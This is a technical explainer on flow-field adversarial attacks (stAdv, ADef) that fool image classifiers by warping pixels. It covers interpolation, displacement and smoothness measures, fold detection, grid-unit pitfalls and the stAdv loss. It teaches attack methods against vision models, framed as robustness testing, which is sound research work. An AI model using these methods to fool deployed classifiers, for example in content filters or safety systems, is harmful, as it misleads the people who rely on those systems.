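# Spatially transformed adversarial examples: fooling image classifiers by moving pixels along a smooth flow field

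## What a flow-field attack is

A flow-field attack makes an image classifier give a wrong label by slightly moving an image's pixels instead of changing their values directly. The attacker computes a flow field, which has two numbers for each pixel of the output image that specify where in the input image to read that pixel's value. Neighbouring pixels move together, so the image bends slightly and does not become noisy. Researchers use these attacks to test classifiers largely because the usual tests cover only small changes in pixel values, and bending an image can change those values by much more while leaving it looking the same.

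*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced stAdv, the best-known version of the attack. One of the paper's illustrations uses a photograph of a mountain bike. Inception-v3, a neural network that sorts photographs into the categories of the large ImageNet collection, ranks "mountain bike" first for the original. Xiao and colleagues computed three different flow fields for the photograph and applied each one to produce a warped image. The top labels for the three warped images are goldfish, Maltese dog and tabby cat, though a person can barely tell the four pictures apart. Nearly 90% of the movement fell on the bike in every case, even though the photograph has other objects in it, and the three fields differed mainly in the direction of the shifts. Xiao and colleagues chose this single example, so it shows what the attack can do but not how often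 it succeeds.

### The vocabulary

A classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest logit. To get a photo of a bike labeled as a goldfish, the attacker has to make the goldfish logit higher than all the others.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong label, as in the bike example. The success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal, so 90% is a stronger result for a targeted attack than for an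 untargeted one. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the classifier. In a white-box attack, they have the classifier itself and can compute its gradients, which measure how much each score would change if each input number changed a little. Few real attackers have this much access, but NIST recommends testing with it to find out how the system performs in the worst case. With query-only access, the attacker submits images and gets back scores, or sometimes just the final label. NIST reports that recent attacks of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, which requires even less access, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a substitute classifier and tries the resulting images on the real target. A classifier that withstands transferred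 images may still fail badly against an attack computed from its own gradients, so a success rate is nearly meaningless unless the attacker's access is stated.

That leaves the size of the change. Write $r$ for the list of differences between the altered image and the original, with one entry per pixel and colour channel. The two usual measures are

$$\|r\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j r_j^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|r\|_\infty=\max_j |r_j| .$$

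The L2 norm adds up changes over the whole image, while the L-infinity norm is the largest single change. An Lp ball is the set of all images within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, measured in one of these norms.

Most robustness work takes place inside such a ball. Its standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

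$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss (large when the classifier with parameters $\theta$ does badly on the true label $y$), $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest point of the ball whenever a step has left it. Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Before each update, the trainer replaces the training images with attacked versions and teaches the network the correct labels for those. Formally the trainer looks for

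$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right],$$

with $S$ the set of changes the attacker may make. PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner maximum.

In that expression, $S$ determines which altered images the classifier is trained against. Mądry and colleagues used an L-infinity ball and called fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research. An Lp-trained classifier, meaning one trained this way with an Lp ball as $S$, has been trained against images in the ball, but the formula gives no guarantee about images outside it.

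### Geometry instead of paint

Xiao and colleagues explain their attack using a distinction from computer graphics. How an object looks in a picture depends on lighting and material, which determine how bright each point is, and on geometry, which determines where each point appears. Earlier attacks changed only the brightness, adding a faint pattern to the pixel values as if the light had shifted or the surface were speckled. A flow-field attack moves the points instead, leaving the lighting and material unchanged.

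Lp norms measure small shifts badly. In a 28-by-28 image whose left half is white (0) and right half is black (1), shifting everything one pixel to the right changes only one column of 28 pixels, from 1 to 0. The L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 distance is $\sqrt{28}$, about 5.3. Moving every pixel of the original by 0.1 towards grey visibly fades the image, but the L-infinity distance is only 0.1 and the L2 distance is 2.8. By both measures, the faded image is closer to the original than the shifted one, even though the shifted one shows the same picture. Even a half-pixel shift, with values between pixels interpolated, gives an L-infinity distance of 0.5.

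Real attacks show the same gap. In *ADef*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) built a deformation attack of the same name from repeated linearised steps. They ran it white-box on Inception-v3 with ImageNet photographs, steering each image towards the label the network ranked second, and counted a success only if no pixel moved more than 3 pixels. ADef succeeded on 98.94% of the photographs that the network had originally labelled correctly. Those made up 77.56% of the total, so robust accuracy under this attack works out at about 0.8%. In the successful cases, the longest flow vector in each image averaged 0.60 pixels, while the largest change in a pixel value averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Alaifari and colleagues give 2/255, or about 0.008, as a common L-infinity limit for ImageNet classifiers. The average warp exceeded that limit by a factor of about 26, so a test confined to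 the L-infinity ball would exclude a typical image from this attack.

Warps and Lp balls each contain images that the other lacks, so a classifier can in principle resist either one and fail on the other. A warp can only reuse values that are already nearby. Moving pixels within a patch of clear sky changes nothing, whereas a pixel-value attack can write a faint pattern there. Warps have an effect where brightness changes over a short distance, which is why Xiao and colleagues found the largest displacements near the edges of objects, and why the ADef formula yields small vectors wherever the image is flat.

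### How the method came about

The attack's tools come from work on improving image recognition. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a module that lets a network straighten, crop or rescale its own input before classifying it. For instance, the network can find a tilted digit in a cluttered image and turn it upright. The module predicts a transformation, converts it into a grid of positions, and reads the input at those positions.

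Training it was difficult. If each output pixel copies the nearest input pixel, a tiny change in the reading position usually changes nothing and occasionally causes a jump, so the gradient carries no useful information. Jaderberg and colleagues instead blended the four surrounding pixels in proportion to their closeness. The output then changes gradually as the reading position moves, and gradients can flow back through the warp to the positions. They did this to train a helpful module, but an attacker needs the same gradients to find positions that fool a classifier.

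*View Synthesis by Appearance Flow* (Zhou, Tulsiani and colleagues, 2016) replaced a handful of transformation parameters with a separate reading position for every pixel. The task was to produce a new view of an object, such as a car or a chair, from one photograph taken at another angle. Networks that generated the new view from scratch gave blurry results. Zhou and colleagues' network instead predicted, for each pixel of the new view, which place in the old view to copy from. Every colour in the output therefore came from the original view of the object, and textures and edges stayed sharper. Xiao and colleagues cite this preservation of identity and structure as a reason to expect warped adversarial examples to look real.

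Earlier work had already given some evidence that geometric changes could fool classifiers. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2019) credits Fawzi and Frossard with first observing, in 2015, that small rotations and shifts fool networks on MNIST (28-by-28 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes).

Two groups then used free deformation to attack classifiers at about the same time. Xiao and colleagues presented stAdv in 2018 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. ADef grew out of Gauksson's master's thesis at ETH Zurich, *Adversarial perturbations and deformations for convolutional neural networks*, dated 15 December 2017. It appeared at ICLR a year after stAdv (Alberti, *Adversarial deformations for DNNs*, 2019). Alaifari and colleagues write that they came across the stAdv paper while writing their ADef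 paper. The two methods search for the flow field in quite different ways, which is consistent with the groups having worked independently. Flow-field attacks are still used. *ARMOR* (2026), a system that combines several attacks against classifiers of real and fake images, includes one alongside the older pixel-value methods.

### A free flow field and a whole-image motion

The phrase "spatial attack" covers two kinds of attack that behave very differently under test. In a free flow field, the attacker chooses two numbers for each pixel, or 178,802 numbers for a 299-by-299 image, the size Xiao and colleagues used for their ImageNet-style experiments. In the kind Engstrom and colleagues studied, the attacker chooses three numbers for an image of any size: one angle to rotate the whole image, and one horizontal and one vertical distance to shift it.

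The second kind is mathematically a special case of the first. A shift gives every pixel the same flow vector, and a rotation gives each pixel a vector whose length grows with the pixel's distance from the centre. But the second kind typically moves pixels much further. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees. At the middle of one side of a CIFAR-10 image, 16 pixels from the centre, a 30-degree rotation moves a point by more than 8 pixels, which a viewer would easily notice. They claim that a tilted aeroplane is still obviously an aeroplane, whereas stAdv and ADef are claimed to make changes that the viewer doesn't see.

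Because three numbers describe a rotation and shift, an attacker can try a fine grid of combinations. Engstrom and colleagues tested this on a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.62% accuracy on untouched images. Grid search over rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels reduced accuracy to 2.80%, and keeping the worst of ten random tries per image reduced it to 20.13%. Both methods need only query access. Following the gradient was less effective, leaving accuracy at 62.69%, even though it requires white-box access. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to the many local peaks in the loss over the three parameters, where a gradient search gets stuck.

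For free flow fields, by contrast, gradient search works well. ADef relies entirely on gradients and needed about four steps on average to fool Inception-v3. With so many directions available, there is probably almost always one that increases the loss. But grid search is infeasible, since even two candidate values for each number in the field would give $2^{178{,}802}$ combinations. A tester whose free-flow attack fails therefore knows only that this particular search found nothing, whereas one who has tried a fine grid of rotations knows fairly well how the classifier does on all the rotations in the range.

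*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that stAdv-style attacks tend to rearrange pixels within particular regions rather than transform the whole shape, however heavily the attacker weights smoothness. The same was true of the bike, where the movement stayed on one object. The paper concludes that such attacks probe local spatial weakness, so a good score against rotations is poor evidence of robustness to them.

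### The order of the work

Testing a classifier with a free flow field starts with defining the warp and how to measure its size. Published displacements use more than one unit, and setting a limit in the wrong one invalidates every later result. The next step is to search for a flow field that changes the label. The stAdv approach adds a smoothness penalty, a sum of the differences between neighbouring flow vectors, to the loss, and the optimiser balances the two. The alternative is a displacement limit, a hard cap on how far any pixel may move, which makes results on different classifiers easier to compare.

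An adversarial example must also look natural, so after finding a flow field that changes the label, the tester has to check that people still find the image natural. The tester can then try the attack on the classifiers of most interest, the Lp-trained ones, because their robustness claims rest on a set of images that excludes most effective warps. If these classifiers fail, the defender can train on warped images or try to clean the input before classifying it. A failed search for a warp that changes the label proves little, so the last and hardest job is to prove, for a given image and a given limit on the flow, that no allowed warp does so.

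## Warping an image and measuring the size of the warp

A program applies a flow field one output pixel at a time. It fills the pixel at column $u$ and row $v$ with the input's value at $(u+\Delta u,\ v+\Delta v)$, where $(\Delta u,\Delta v)$ is that pixel's flow vector. This position usually lies between pixel centres, so the value is a blend of the four pixels around it. Call their values $x_{00}$ (top left), $x_{10}$ (top right), $x_{01}$ (bottom left) and $x_{11}$ (bottom right), and let $a$ and $b$ be the distances in pixels from the top-left centre to the reading position, rightwards and downwards. The bilinear formula for the output value is

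$$x'=(1-a)(1-b)\,x_{00}+a(1-b)\,x_{10}+(1-a)b\,x_{01}+ab\,x_{11}.$$

The four weights add up to 1 and none is negative, so the result always lies between the smallest and the largest of the four values. As Alaifari and colleagues point out, a warp therefore never produces an impossible pixel value, though a pixel-value attack can. This depends on the interpolation method, since bicubic interpolation can overshoot the valid range, according to the manual page for *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample*, the warping function in the machine-learning library PyTorch.

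In a colour image, the same flow normally applies to the red, green and blue channels. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) instead splits the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels and warps only the colour channels, so a flow of a given size has a different visible effect than it does in stAdv.

Each flow vector points from an output pixel to the place in the input where its value is read, so every output pixel gets exactly one value. If the vectors instead gave the destination of each input pixel, pixel 2 of a row could move to position 3 while pixel 3 stayed put. Position 3 would then receive two values and position 2 would receive none, and the program would need extra rules to handle both. Reading from output to input also means that each output pixel depends only on its own two flow numbers, which keeps the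 gradient simple. The drawback is that the picture moves in the opposite direction to the vectors. For example, a flow of $(1,0)$ everywhere reads each value from one pixel to the right, so the picture shifts left.

Some reading positions may fall outside the input. Alaifari and colleagues rule out flows that cause this. PyTorch can fill in zeros, repeat the border value or reflect the image at its border. It uses zeros by default, which darkens the rim of a photograph even when the flow is tiny. An attack could exploit that dark rim without bending the image, so the other two options are better for testing.

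### Why a small shift is a large change in pixel values

Suppose a row of four pixels has values [0, 0, 1, 1], an edge between two flat areas, and every pixel has a flow of 0.3 pixel to the right. Pixel 2 takes its value from position 2.3 and gets $0.7\times 0+0.3\times 1=0.3$. Pixels 1 and 3 take theirs from inside flat areas, so they don't change. Pixel 4 takes its value from past the border, where the border value is repeated, so it stays at 1. The warped row is [0, 0.3, 1, 1].

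Shifting the row produces an L-infinity change of 0.3, about 9.6 times the limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) that Aydin and colleagues used when they attacked adversarially trained classifiers. To stay within that limit, the row could shift by no more than 0.031 pixel.

The general rule comes from rearranging the bilinear formula. For a pixel that starts at the top-left position,

$$x'-x_{00}=a(x_{10}-x_{00})+b(x_{01}-x_{00})+ab\,(x_{00}-x_{10}-x_{01}+x_{11}).$$

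The first two brackets are the differences between the pixel and its neighbours to the right and below, which together make up the image gradient. The last term contains the product $ab$, which shrinks faster than $a$ or $b$: at 0.1 pixel in each direction it is only 0.01. Leaving it out gives the first-order rule

$$x'-x\;\approx\;\Delta u\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial u}+\Delta v\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial v}=\nabla x\cdot f .$$

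A pixel's value changes by about the image gradient times the displacement, counting only the part of the displacement along the gradient. The gradient is zero in flat areas, so a flow has no effect there. At an edge, the gradient points across the edge, so moving pixels parallel to it also changes nothing, while moving them across it changes their values quickly. On a full-contrast edge one pixel wide, the change in value equals the displacement in pixels.

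This is why warps leave Lp balls so easily. Most photographs contain at least one sharp edge, and one is enough to determine the L-infinity norm. Shifting the image by 0.008 pixel across a full-contrast edge reaches the usual ImageNet limit of 2/255. The L2 norm rises more gradually, with the square root of the number of edge pixels that move.

The same rule tells an attacker where to push. Let $F$ be a score that the attacker wants to raise, such as the goldfish logit minus the bike logit. By the chain rule, the effect of pixel $p$'s flow vector on the score is

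$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial f_p}\approx\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_p}\,\nabla x_p ,$$

summed over the colour channels. The first factor measures how much the classifier reacts to the pixel's value, and the second how much the value reacts to the displacement. Both have to be large for a flow vector to be useful. ADef takes its steps from this product, and stAdv's optimiser gets the corresponding derivative through the warp.

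Most people would start the search at zero flow, where every reading position sits exactly on a pixel centre and bilinear interpolation has a kink. In the row above, the slope at pixel 2 is 1 towards the right and 0 towards the left. Jaderberg and colleagues say that such points require a sub-gradient, roughly a stand-in slope for a function with kinks. But their printed formula gives weight 1 to the pixel itself and weight 0 to both horizontal neighbours there, so it returns the pixel's own value instead of a difference between pixels. For example, a flat area of value 1 would get a slope of 1 instead of 0. Code can avoid this error by always taking the difference between the pixel and its neighbour on one fixed side. Starting from a small random flow avoids the kinks.

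### Blur, and the control for it

Interpolation averages neighbouring pixels, so a warp also blurs the image a little. The blur is strongest in a fine pattern of alternating pixels, such as [0, 1, 0, 1]. A shift of 0.3 pixel turns the zeros into 0.3 and the ones into 0.7, which cuts the contrast from 1 to 0.4. A shift of half a pixel turns every value into 0.5, while a shift of exactly one pixel causes no blur.

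The blur builds up if a program repeatedly warps an already warped image. Three successive shifts of 0.1 pixel turn [0, 0, 1, 1] into roughly [0.03, 0.27, 1, 1], whereas a single shift of 0.3 gives [0, 0.3, 1, 1]. The repeated shifts blur the edge into the first pixel, which stays at 0 after the single shift. Zhang and Wang (2019) warn about this in *Joint Adversarial Training* and recommend adding up the changes to the flow and warping the original image once with the total. ADef's basic procedure warps its own output at each step, and Alaifari and colleagues report the size of the summed flow, which approximates the true combined displacement when there are few steps.

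If a classifier changes its label after a warp, the cause may be the bending or the blur from interpolation. Testing on the original image can't separate the two. A better control is a random flow of the same size and similar smoothness, applied with the same interpolation. If the label stays the same under random flows but changes under the attacker's flow, the change is due to the particular flow the attacker found.

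Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, give a recipe for such flows. Each component of the flow is a sum of sine waves,

$$\tau_u(u,v)=\sum_{i^2+j^2\le c^2} C_{ij}\,\sin(i\pi u)\,\sin(j\pi v),$$

where $u$ and $v$ run from 0 to 1 across the image and $i$ and $j$ are positive whole numbers. The coefficients $C_{ij}$ are normally distributed random numbers with mean 0 and variance $T/(i^2+j^2)$. A larger $T$ makes the flow longer, and a larger cut-off $c$ allows finer wiggles. The sines are zero at the border, so the picture's frame stays still. To match an attack, a tester can draw one of these fields and multiply it by a constant until its largest displacement equals the attack's.

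Petrini and colleagues warped test images with random flows of about one pixel on average and, for comparison, added random noise with the same L2 size. Before training, the warps and the noise changed the networks' outputs about equally. In trained ResNet and EfficientNet classifiers, the squared change from the warps was generally between a hundredth and a tenth of that from the noise. So good classifiers learn to tolerate typical smooth warps far better than the warps' L2 size would suggest. The experiment measured average changes in the output, so it doesn't show how often a random warp would flip a label or whether classifiers would tolerate a flow chosen to fool them.

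Petrini and colleagues also compared bilinear interpolation with Gaussian interpolation, which averages over a soft-edged neighbourhood. The choice mattered when the average displacement was well below one pixel, but made no difference once it reached about one pixel. Many attack flows are in the lower range, so the control has to use the same interpolation as the attack.

### ADef's warps against the usual Lp limits

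Besides the Inception-v3 test described earlier, Alaifari and colleagues ran ADef on a second ImageNet classifier and two MNIST classifiers, with the same white-box access and 3-pixel limit. On MNIST, the attack could aim for any wrong label. The averages again cover only successful attacks.

| Classifier | Image width (pixels) | Mean largest displacement (pixels) | Same, as share of width | Mean L-infinity change (0 to 1 scale) | Common L-infinity limit | Change divided by limit |
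|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 28 | 1.20 | 4.3% | 0.75 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.5 to 7.5 |
| MNIST-B | 28 | 1.08 | 3.9% | 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.6 to 7.7 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 299 | 0.60 | 0.20% | 0.20 | 2/255 | 26 |
| ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 224 | 0.56 | 0.25% | 0.19 | 2/255 | 24 |

The average successful warp is outside the common Lp ball in every row. The MNIST changes are close to the maximum of 1 because a pen stroke goes from blank to full ink within a pixel or two, so a one-pixel displacement can turn a blank pixel into an inked one or the reverse. Photographs have softer edges and needed shorter displacements, but the common limits for them are also much tighter, so the excess is larger.

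The MNIST warps are about twice as large as the ImageNet ones when measured in pixels, and 16 to 21 times as large when measured as a share of the image's width. Alaifari and colleagues conclude that, after accounting for resolution, the ImageNet classifiers are much more vulnerable to deformation than the MNIST ones.

Individual images vary a lot around these averages. Among the ImageNet examples that the paper prints for Inception-v3, the largest displacement was 2.791 pixels in one image and only 0.061 in another. Even a 0.061-pixel shift perpendicular to a full-contrast edge would change pixel values at the edge by about eight times the 2/255 limit.

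### Measuring the flow itself

Since Lp norms describe warps so poorly, researchers measure the flow field. Write $f_p$ for the flow vector at pixel $p$, $N(p)$ for the pixels next to it, and $n$ for the number of pixels. The smoothness penalty that stAdv adds to its loss is

$$\sum_p\sum_{q\in N(p)}\|f_p-f_q\|_2 ,$$

while the largest displacement and the root-mean-square flow are

$$\max_p\|f_p\|_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_p\|f_p\|_2^2}.$$

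Three flows on a 28-by-28 image show how far these measures can disagree: a translation by one pixel, a rotation by 10 degrees about the centre, and a checkerboard in which alternate pixels take their values from 0.3 pixels to the right and 0.3 pixels to the left.

| Flow | Difference between neighbours (pixels) | Smoothness penalty | Largest displacement (pixels) | Root-mean-square flow (pixels) |
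|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation by 1 pixel | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 0.17 | 527 | 3.33 | 1.99 |
| Checkerboard of ±0.3 pixel | 0.60 | 1,814 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A rotation by angle $\theta$ moves a point at distance $r$ from the centre by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$, which is $0.174\,r$ for 10 degrees. Neighbouring pixels are 1 pixel apart, so their flow vectors differ by 0.174 pixel anywhere in the image. The corner pixels are 19.1 pixels from the centre and move by 3.33 pixels.

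The checkerboard has the smallest displacement of the three but by far the largest smoothness penalty. It visibly damages the image. On a vertical edge whose rows are [0, 0, 1, 1], it leaves every other row unchanged and turns the rows between into [0, 0.3, 0.7, 1], so a clean edge becomes ragged. The translation keeps the picture intact, and its smoothness penalty is zero, as it would be even for a translation of ten pixels.

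Capping one measure therefore doesn't limit the others. An attack that limits only the smoothness penalty can slide the whole picture a long way, and one that limits only the largest displacement can produce rough flows. Zhang and Wang favour a displacement limit, arguing that total smoothness doesn't measure how strong an attack is, which makes classifiers hard to compare. They suggest a limit of about 1% of the image's size, or roughly 0.3 pixel for a 32-pixel image. They acknowledge that images resemble the original less as the limit approaches 1 pixel, because their attack doesn't penalise roughness.

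Making a flow smoother can also make its displacements larger. When Alaifari and colleagues smoothed ADef's flow more heavily against Inception-v3, the mean largest displacement rose from 0.53 to 1.17 pixels and the mean L-infinity change from 0.16 to 0.37. The success rate fell from 99.1% to 67.5%, and the averages leave out the failures, so they probably understate how much smoothing increased both measures. An attack with smoother flows can therefore look weaker than one with rougher flows when they are compared by displacement alone, but stronger when they are compared by the penalty.

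The penalty is a sum, so it grows with the size of the image. The same 10-degree rotation would score about 62,000 on a 299-by-299 image. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues report a quantity that they also call total variation, but it is the square root of an average of squared differences, so its values aren't comparable with the penalty's. Some limits apply to each component of the flow vector, not to its length. In a version of their attack that they call "subpixel", Aydin and colleagues keep the horizontal and vertical displacements each below 1 pixel, but the length of a diagonal vector can still come close to $\sqrt2$, about 1.41 pixels.

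Bending energy is another measure of roughness. *AutoFFS* (2026) uses it when deforming medical scans until a set of classifiers assigns a chosen label, to help plan facial feminization surgery. Bending energy is usually the sum of the squared second derivatives of the flow, so it depends on changes in the flow's slope but not on the slope itself. A translation scores zero because its flow is constant, and a rotation scores zero because its flow changes at a constant rate across the image, but the checkerboard still scores badly. Of these measures, bending energy therefore penalizes whole-image motions the least, and it would need to be combined with a displacement limit.

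None of these numbers is a property of the warped image, because different flows can produce the same image. For example, an attacker might move a plain dark disc on a plain white background by one pixel. The flow has to be correct at the disc's rim, but elsewhere it can be zero or one pixel, since the reading position stays within the same flat colour. A constant flow of one pixel gives a smoothness penalty of zero and a root-mean-square flow of 1. A flow that is zero away from the rim produces an identical image, but with a large penalty and a small root-mean-square value. Alaifari and colleagues note more generally that the size of a flow is not a distance between images. A tester therefore can't check a claimed displacement from a published image without its flow field.

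It also means that the smoothness of the flow is separate from the smoothness of the pixel changes. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, say they know of no established smoothness measure for adversarial perturbations and propose several. Some of them measure how much blurring alters the pattern of pixel changes. A translation has the smoothest possible flow, but its pixel changes are thin lines along the edges, such as [0, 0.3, 0, 0] in the row above. Blurring alters those lines a great deal, so the translation would count as rough by such a measure. This kind of measure suits the pixel-value attacks that Duhme and colleagues studied, but it shouldn't replace a measure of the flow.

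### Folding

A flow can also be so rough that it folds the image instead of bending it. If the map from each output pixel $p$ to its reading position $p+f_p$ is one-to-one, neighbouring output pixels read from the input in their original order. Suppose that in the row [0, 0, 1, 1], pixel 2 has a flow of 0.6 pixel to the right and pixel 3 has a flow of 0.6 pixel to the left. They read at positions 2.6 and 2.4, so their order is swapped and the output is [0, 0.6, 0.4, 1]. The edge now rises, dips and rises again, whereas the original edge rose only once. Petrini and colleagues show that flows that are too strong break a single region of a photograph into several pieces.

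In one dimension a fold appears when the flow drops by more than 1 pixel from one pixel to the next. In two dimensions the test uses the Jacobian determinant of the map,

$$\det J=\Big(1+\frac{\partial\Delta u}{\partial u}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\partial\Delta v}{\partial v}\Big)-\frac{\partial\Delta u}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial\Delta v}{\partial u},$$

which is the factor by which the map stretches a small area. A translation or a rotation gives 1 everywhere. A value of zero means that the map has squashed an area flat, and a negative value means that it has turned the area over like a page. The test is standard in medical image registration, the matching of one scan to another by warping. *A survey on deep learning in medical image registration* (2023) gives the condition for a continuous map as a positive determinant everywhere.

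A flow field has values only at the pixels, so a program has to estimate the derivatives from differences, usually the central difference, which can miss folds. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) examined this method in *On Finite Difference Jacobian Computation in Deformable Image Registration*. It compares a pixel's left and right neighbours and skips the pixel itself. If the checkerboard flow uses 0.6 pixel instead of 0.3, the flow at adjacent pixels differs by 1.2, so half of the adjacent pairs swap order, and a difference between adjacent pixels gives a determinant of $1-1.2=-0.2$ there. But the left and right neighbours of any pixel have the same flow, so the central difference is zero and the determinant is 1, the same as for no deformation.

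Liu and colleagues replace the central difference with differences to adjacent pixels. Each pixel forms four small triangles, each with one horizontal and one vertical neighbour. Each triangle has its own determinant, and the flow is free of folds if all four are positive at every pixel. Checking only one of the four triangles at each pixel covers half of the image's area. They also show that central differences can miss folded pixels but never overcount them, so finding no folds this way is weak evidence that there are none.

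A displacement limit below about 0.354 pixel makes the determinant test unnecessary, because the flow then cannot fold the image. Each triangle has two sides of 1 pixel and is 0.707 pixel across at its narrowest. To turn a triangle over, the flow must first bring its three corners into a straight line, which requires moving at least one corner by half that width. Zhang and Wang's limit of 0.3 pixel for CIFAR-10 is below the threshold, while ADef's limit of 3 pixels is far above it. Neither the stAdv objective nor the ADef algorithm includes a determinant test, so anyone who uses them to find natural-looking warps should run one afterwards.

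Petrini and colleagues use a stricter condition, which requires a step in any direction in the output to move the reading position at least partly in the same direction. This guarantees that the map doesn't fold, but it also rejects some maps that don't fold, such as a quarter turn of the whole image. The difference rarely matters for the small flows used in an attack.

### Pixels and grid coordinates

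Everything so far has been in pixels, but the warping functions in common use take coordinates on a scale from −1 at one side of the image to 1 at the other, whatever its size. Jaderberg and colleagues use this scale, as does PyTorch's function. The same displacement on this scale covers more pixels in a larger image.

The conversion depends on a setting named align_corners. When it is off, −1 and 1 mark the outer edges of the first and last pixels, so in an image $W$ pixels wide, one pixel equals $2/W$. When it is on, −1 and 1 mark the centres of those pixels, so one pixel equals $2/(W-1)$.

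| | 32-pixel image | 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel in grid units, align_corners off | 0.0625 | 0.00893 |
| 1 pixel in grid units, align_corners on | 0.0645 | 0.00897 |
| 0.3 pixel in grid units (off) | 0.01875 | 0.00268 |
| 0.01 grid units in pixels (off) | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 grid units in pixels (off) | 4.8 | 33.6 |

The last row shows what happens when somebody means 0.3 pixels but passes 0.3 to the function. The attack gets 16 times the intended displacement on a 32-pixel image and 112 times on a 224-pixel image. The opposite mistake makes a classifier look robust because the attack barely moves the pixels. On an image that isn't square, one grid unit covers a different number of pixels horizontally and vertically, so a circular limit in grid units allows more movement along the longer side.

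The unit of a published flow budget isn't always obvious. *SSTA* (2023), a flow-field attack on classifiers that take 224-pixel images, describes its budget as a small number such as 0.01. In grid units that would be about 1.1 pixels, which is a substantial warp. If the unit is pixels, the first-order rule implies that the warp could change a full-contrast edge by only about 0.01.

Xiao and colleagues report an average root-mean-square flow of 0.000211 for their 299-by-299 ImageNet-style images, 0.00276 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0518 for MNIST, but give no unit. If the first figure were in pixels, the largest displacement in each image could average at most $299\times0.000211$, or 0.063 pixel, and only if a single pixel moved in each image. ADef's average largest displacement against the same type of network was 0.60 pixel, even though ADef had the easier target label, so the figure is probably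 not in pixels. In grid units, it would be about 0.03 pixel averaged over the whole image, which leaves room for much longer vectors on the main object. Grid units are more plausible, but this is an inference, so these numbers are not a reliable displacement limit.

Even a limit stated in pixels should be reported with the image size. If a tester enlarges an image from 32 to 224 pixels wide before classifying it, a displacement of 0.3 pixels becomes 2.1 pixels.

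Old attack code can also give different results on a new installation of PyTorch, which turned align_corners on by default up to version 1.2.0 and has turned it off since. This changes the size of a pixel only slightly, by about 3% at 32 pixels. The error is worse when the code builds its grid of starting positions for one setting and reads the image with the other. If the grid runs from −1 to 1 inclusive, which is correct with align_corners on, but the function reads it with align_corners off, the function samples the first pixel in each row from the outer edge of the image, half a pixel away from that pixel's centre. The whole image shrinks slightly towards its centre, and the corner pixels are displaced by 0.71 pixel before the attack has begun, more than twice a limit of 0.3.

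Two quick checks catch most of these mistakes. A flow of zero should return the original image, apart from rounding error. A constant horizontal flow intended to be one pixel should shift the image by exactly one column, with no blur.

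## The penalised attack, stAdv, step by step

Because stAdv has a smoothness penalty but no displacement limit, how far the pixels move depends on the penalty's weight and where the optimiser stops. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without those settings.

### The objective

Write $x_f$ for the warp of an image $x$ by a flow field $f$. Xiao and colleagues look for the flow that minimises

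$$L_{\text{adv}}(x,f)+\tau\,L_{\text{flow}}(f),$$

where $L_{\text{flow}}$ is the smoothness penalty and $\tau$ is its weight. For a target label $t$, the misclassification loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x,f)=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}\,g(x_f)_i-g(x_f)_t,\;-\kappa\Big).$$

Here $g(x_f)_i$ is the logit for label $i$. The inner maximum is the highest logit among labels other than the target, so the difference is how far the target's logit is below it. The difference becomes negative once the target has the highest logit.

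Suppose the logits for a photograph are 9 for mountain bike, 6 for unicycle and 2 for goldfish. With goldfish as the target, the gap between its logit and the highest other logit is 7. If a warp changes the three logits to 5, 6 and 4, the gap falls to 2, and unicycle now has the highest logit.

Xiao and colleagues took this loss from Carlini and Wagner's 2017 pixel-value attack. An optimiser can't use the predicted label directly, because almost every small change to the flow leaves it unchanged. The logits do change a little, so their gradient shows how to adjust the flow. For an untargeted attack, the corresponding gap is the true label's logit minus the highest other logit.

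The number $\kappa$ sets how far the target class must lead before the loss stops falling. With $\kappa=5$ the target must lead by 5, and with $\kappa=0$ it only has to tie. Xiao and colleagues print $\kappa$ where Carlini and Wagner's loss has $-\kappa$. This doesn't affect their results, because they use $\kappa=0$ throughout. But with $\kappa=5$ in the printed formula, the loss stops falling while the target still trails by 5, and the label may never change.

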